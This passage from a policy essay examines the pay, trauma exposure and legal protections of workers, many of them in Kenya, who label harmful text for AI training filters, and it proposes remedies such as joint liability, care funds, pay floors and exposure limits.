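The protections on pay are weaker. Platforms must pay what they owe in full and on time, but only employees are guaranteed the minimum wage. Governments only have to consider extending it to other workers. Kenya's minimum wage is also only about 52 percent of the living wage in rural Kericho.

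Workers may leave a situation that they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. This right fits a sudden hazard such as a gas leak better than the gradual harm of reading about abuse for months. An annotator who already has nightmares could argue that the next batch of passages is an imminent danger, but a court might not agree.

Governments must also allocate responsibilities between platforms and intermediaries. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193*, a summary from an EU research agency, calls these "joint responsibilities", but the convention's text is weaker than that, and a government could arguably comply by assigning nearly all of them to the intermediary. Like the EU directive, the convention places no duties on the customer.

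The convention takes effect 12 months after two countries ratify it, so it can't bind anyone before mid-2027, and it will bind only countries that have ratified it. The United States, where many of the largest developers are based, voted against it, and the United Kingdom abstained. The ILO ran out of time to finish a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance. If negotiators return to it, the recommendation would be a good place for advice on exposure limits.

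### Due diligence in supply chains

The EU's corporate sustainability due diligence directive requires very large companies to look for human rights harms in their own operations and among their business partners, and to act on what they find. This duty can extend from a developer to an outsourcing firm in another country.

Lawmakers narrowed the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*, it now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover. Fines can't exceed 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Google and Meta are far above the threshold, but a foreign developer with modest European sales would be exempt no matter how much data labeling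 it bought.

Companies also have plenty of time to prepare, since member states have until July 26, 2028 to pass national laws and the duties start a year later, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks corporate conduct, called the changes a "massive rollback" but still considers the directive a landmark.

Due diligence doesn't set a wage or a limit on hours. The European Union states in the recitals (the explanatory opening) of the amending directive that due diligence complements specific laws on labor, working time and workplace safety, which stay outside its scope. A company could therefore review its labeling supplier, find that it obeys weak local laws, and argue that the review was enough. Fines go to public authorities, not to annotators who became ill.

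The table compares the three instruments for two people who label the same text.

| Rule | When it applies | Freelancer on a labeling platform in Poland | Employee of an outsourcing firm in Nairobi | Duties of the developer that buys the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Through national laws, due December 2, 2026 | Covered once Poland passes its law | Not covered | None as a customer |
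| ILO Convention 193 | Mid-2027 at the earliest | Covered if Poland ratifies | Covered if Kenya ratifies and the firm counts as a platform or intermediary | None as a customer |
| EU due diligence directive | July 26, 2029 | Indirectly, if the developer is large enough | Indirectly, if the developer is large enough | Must look for and address harms |

### AI laws

Laws on AI mostly don't cover the people who prepare the training data. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's 2025 template for this summary covers the size of the data, where it came from, and what the developer did to keep illegal material out, but not labor. OpenAI could therefore mention classifiers in its summary for GPT-6 Astra without saying who labeled the examples used to train them.

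California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither sets terms for data workers, and a labeler's breakdown isn't the kind of incident they cover. SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to the developer's own employees who work on catastrophic risks, so an annotator at an outsourcing firm couldn't rely on them.

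### Kenya

A Kenyan court ruled in 2026 that outsourced workers may join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). The ruling could help annotators organize. Daniel Motaung lost his job at Sama for trying to do so. The right to benefit from collective agreements may help annotators less. An agency cleaner in a factory can benefit from the agreement that covers the factory's staff, but annotators often work in the outsourcing firm's own building, where there may be no agreement.

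Parliament could have the opposite effect if it passes the bill to limit outsourcing firms' liability. The government wants the industry's jobs, and Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that this has led it to side with Meta in practice. Her article is an opinion piece, but the motive is plausible in a country where 1,108 people lost their jobs at once when one client left.

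Gathimba's article also shows how fragile a local court's power over a foreign company can be. In a separate case about hate speech in Ethiopia, the High Court held that it could hear claims against Meta because Facebook posts were being reviewed at a center in Nairobi when the petition was filed in December 2022. Meta told the court that the work there stopped three months later. If the court's jurisdiction depended on that center, people who sued after the work stopped might have had more trouble getting their claims heard. A developer that only buys labels by email has even less of a presence in Kenya.

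### Voluntary standards

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI developers and civil society groups, published guidelines in 2022 for companies that buy data work. Under the guidelines, buyers should pay at least a local living wage, test tasks in a pilot, write clear instructions and give workers a way to raise problems. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, worked with the organization to put the guidelines into practice.

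The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, formed in Nairobi in April 2025, asks for more. In protocols published that June, it calls for limits on daily exposure to traumatic material, realistic quotas, living wages, the right to organize, and mental health support that continues for at least two years after a contract ends. These demands address problems that moderators describe, and most would apply to text annotators with little change. The protocols have no legal force, so they matter only if unions can get them into contracts.

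Developers publish little about their own annotators. In the GPT-4 system card (2023), OpenAI wrote that annotators could opt out of tasks they found unpleasant and report discomfort, and that they received a market wage. In the Claude 4 system card (2025), Anthropic wrote that it works only with data platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe workplaces, and that its procurement contracts set wellness standards for crowd workers. The card didn't reproduce those standards, so outsiders can't check them against the unions' protocols.

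A "market wage" can be lower than a "living wage." The market rate in Nairobi is whatever people with few alternatives accept, so a developer could keep OpenAI's promise of a market wage while paying less than a family needs.

### Disclosure and secrecy

Regulators and unions can't enforce much without knowing who did the labeling. The EU could add a page to its training summary where developers report, for each filter, how many people read text for it, in which countries, through which firms, for how many hours and at what pay. The page should separate labels written by people from those written by models, because even researchers can leave this unclear, as the SafeLM paper did. It should also give the number of distressing documents each person read per day, since automation can reduce the total that people read while increasing the load on each remaining worker.

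Platforms in the EU must already give authorities and workers' representatives the number of workers, their terms and the names of intermediaries, updated every six months, and average hours and income on request. If developers object that similar disclosure would expose trade secrets, a regulator could keep suppliers' names confidential and publish the rest.

Bad publicity is a more serious worry. A developer embarrassed by a figure of $1.50 an hour might drop the supplier instead of raising the pay, and the annotators would lose their income. Disclosure would therefore work better alongside a pay floor, which would leave developers with fewer embarrassing figures to disclose.

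Limiting secrecy agreements would burden developers very little. A law could void any clause that stops workers from discussing pay, hours or symptoms with colleagues, job applicants, doctors, lawyers, unions or regulators, while still letting developers protect private documents and details that would help someone get text past a filter. The European Union has done part of this for platform workers, who must be able to contact each other and their representatives without the platform monitoring them. But Convention 193 requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a firm might claim that its quotas qualify, so it would be safer for the law to list what can never be secret.

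If a worker speaks out, the supplier could still lose its client and the worker's colleagues could lose their jobs. Workers in Nairobi reasonably fear this, but their silence weakens the consent of everyone who applies later, because those applicants know less about the work they are agreeing to do.

### Joint liability

Under joint and several liability, an injured worker can claim the full amount from either the AI developer or the outsourcing firm, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. This matters when the outsourcing firm has little money, because the worker can still claim from the developer. OpenAI's three contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000. If 36 labelers each had a 5 percent risk of an illness that cost ten years of Sama's minimum pay, the expected loss was about $51,000, roughly a quarter of the contracts' value. A firm that competes on price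 is unlikely to set that much aside.

Buying the labels should be enough to make a developer liable, at least for severe categories such as child abuse or torture, even if the developer doesn't run the workplace and can't see who is struggling. If courts hold developers liable only when they control the work, cautious lawyers may advise them to control and know as little as possible, which would leave annotators worse off. Basing liability on the purchase would remove that incentive.

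Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany's government is considering a ban on subcontracting by platforms, which would force them to employ workers directly. A similar ban for AI developers would settle who the employer is. But it would also close outsourcing firms that treat workers decently, and many developers would probably hire in their own countries instead, so joint liability looks like the better first step for workers in Kenya.

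According to Ngugi, the Oversight Lab, which called for compensation in November, argues that the present model leaves workers pursuing claims against a contractor while another company benefits. Joint liability would solve this only if a court has jurisdiction over the developer. Kenyan judges have established jurisdiction over Meta, but slowly. Developers would find it harder to avoid laws in the countries where they are based or sell their models.

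### Care after the job ends

Symptoms can outlast a contract, so the money for treatment has to be set aside before the contract ends. A developer could pay into an independent fund for every hour annotators spend reading severe material, and annotators could see the fund's clinicians without asking their employer.

In the example of 50 annotators who each read for 330 hours, a 5 percent illness rate means 2.5 illnesses. If treatment costs $5,000 a person, which is a guess, and the fund replaces ten years of lost pay at Sama's minimum, the total is about $84,000, or $5.08 for each of the 16,500 hours. If the fund replaced only two years of pay, in line with the length of support that the unions ask for, the charge would be about $1.62 an hour. These charges would add 41 and 13 percent to the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama.

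Deciding who qualifies for the fund is difficult because many people have depression or PTSD for reasons unrelated to work, and nobody can prove what caused a particular case. The fund could treat any former annotator who is ill without asking about the cause, since few healthy people want months of trauma therapy. It could require a clinical interview for lost wages, where the temptation to make a false claim is greater. An assessment before an annotator's first shift would help settle disputes, provided that the clinic keeps the results and the employer never sees them.

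### Pay floors

A pay floor addresses poverty rather than trauma. It should equal a local living wage and cover every hour the work requires, including training, corrections and waiting for tasks. Platforms that pay by the task would have to time the tasks and set rates that meet the floor.

Paying data workers another 15 cents an hour, the gap between Sama's minimum and the Kericho living wage, probably won't destroy their jobs, although the usual objection to higher wages is that buyers will switch to cheaper countries or to machines. At $1 per million tokens, a model can already read the 10,000 documents in the labeling example for $10, whereas three human readers for each document cost $3,000 even at $2 an hour. A developer that still pays people presumably does so because it wants human judgment.

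That reply is weaker for suppliers in poorer countries with lower living wages, which could still undercut suppliers in Nairobi. But a wage floor linked to local prices would apply there too, and the remaining difference would reflect local living costs.

Sama's labelers got a $70 monthly bonus for working with explicit material and lost it when they moved to other projects, so they were paid more to keep working with the text that was hurting them. Employers should raise the base wage instead, or let people keep the bonus for a few months after they switch.

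### Exposure limits and the right to refuse

The unions' most direct proposal for reducing trauma is to limit daily exposure, but the research doesn't support any particular number. A legal limit of two hours a day would be a guess, and it might expose more people by dividing the reading among them. Even so, governments often set safety limits before the science is complete. A reasonable compromise is to require each employer to choose a limit, publish its reasons and record how much severe text each person reads. Regulators could tighten the rules as the records accumulate.

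Limits also slow the work. Someone who reads severe text for two hours a day needs 33 weeks to finish 330 hours, compared with about eight weeks full time. The employer has to find milder work for the other six hours, or the reader loses pay. For pretraining filters, the developer can easily plan for the delay by starting earlier.

OpenAI had understood that Sama's workers could refuse any task without penalty, but moving to milder projects would have cost them their bonus. Workers can refuse freely only if refusing doesn't affect their pay, ratings or contract renewals.

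If many people refuse to read the worst text, it goes to those who don't refuse, who may be the people who need the money most. The developer could instead delete the whole cluster of documents unread. That would also remove some survivors' testimony and court records, which is a real loss for a model that should understand abuse. For the most severe categories, that loss is probably worth accepting when nobody wants to read the documents.

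### Reusing labels

If ten developers each commissioned the 1,500-hour labeling job, people would spend 15,000 hours reading. If the developers shared one set of labels and each spent 150 hours auditing their own filter, the total would be 3,000 hours, or 80 percent less.

If developers shared labels, every filter trained on them would tend to miss the same things, and Minder and colleagues' audit of SafeLM's classifier shows that a published tool can be badly wrong. The separate audits are meant to catch such mistakes, so developers shouldn't share the audits too. The labels also go out of date. A public collection of the worst text on the internet would attract people who enjoy it, so a university or public agency could hold the collection and give developers access under contract.

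Reuse also means fewer jobs for annotators, and it doesn't settle what anyone owes the people who made the original labels. A small licensing fee for each new use could go to the fund that pays for their care.

### Proof that people had to read the text

The necessity test is whether a less harmful method would have done the job. To turn it into a rule, a regulator could require developers to write a short justification before they pay people for more than, say, 100 hours of reading severe material. The justification would explain why existing labels, labels from a model or added good examples aren't enough, and include a small comparison on real documents. University researchers often must meet a similar requirement. For example, the four annotators in the study of hostile language in online media could start only after a separate ethics approval.

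Developers could object that this would slow down safety work, and that a company facing extra paperwork might skip the filter and release a crueler model. The rule should therefore be light. A developer could begin as soon as it filed the justification, and would not need to file anything to add good examples or use a model's labels. A regulator would step in only if the comparison was missing or plainly inadequate. The filing would take only a few pages, and a company that dropped a filter to avoid writing them probably didn't think the filter mattered much.

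Annotators who want the work have a better objection, since the rule could remove a job they would choose. In the example with 50 annotators, the job at $2 an hour leaves them worse off on average, so removing it wouldn't hurt them. But if the job pays a living wage and comes with full care and wage replacement, some annotators might reasonably prefer to take the risk. The case for stopping them then has to rest on suffering that money doesn't make up for.

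### Whether the work would move

Rules that apply only in the country where people do the labeling encourage developers to buy it elsewhere. That risk helps explain why Kenya's government is reluctant to press foreign clients. Rules tied to where a model is sold are harder to avoid. The EU's due diligence directive already works this way for foreign companies, and so does the training summary, which developers must publish to sell general-purpose models in Europe.

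The cost is unlikely to drive developers out of a market that large. For the 1,500-hour job, the higher charge for care adds about $7,600, and a living wage adds at most about $2,300, even if Nairobi's living wage is twice Kericho's. Together these add up to about 28 percent of what Tice and colleagues paid to train one small model, but half of 1 percent of the cost of training the same model on a corpus as large as DeepSeek's. The expense would be harder for small research groups to absorb, but they can reuse old labels or read a few hundred documents themselves.

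The bigger threat to annotators' jobs is that models will do the labeling. Several of these proposals would speed that up, and people who have spent years in data work will need time to find other work. Developers could promise three months' notice or pay when they end a labeling contract. For 50 people on Sama's minimum salary, three months' pay would cost $35,700, about as much as one small training run.
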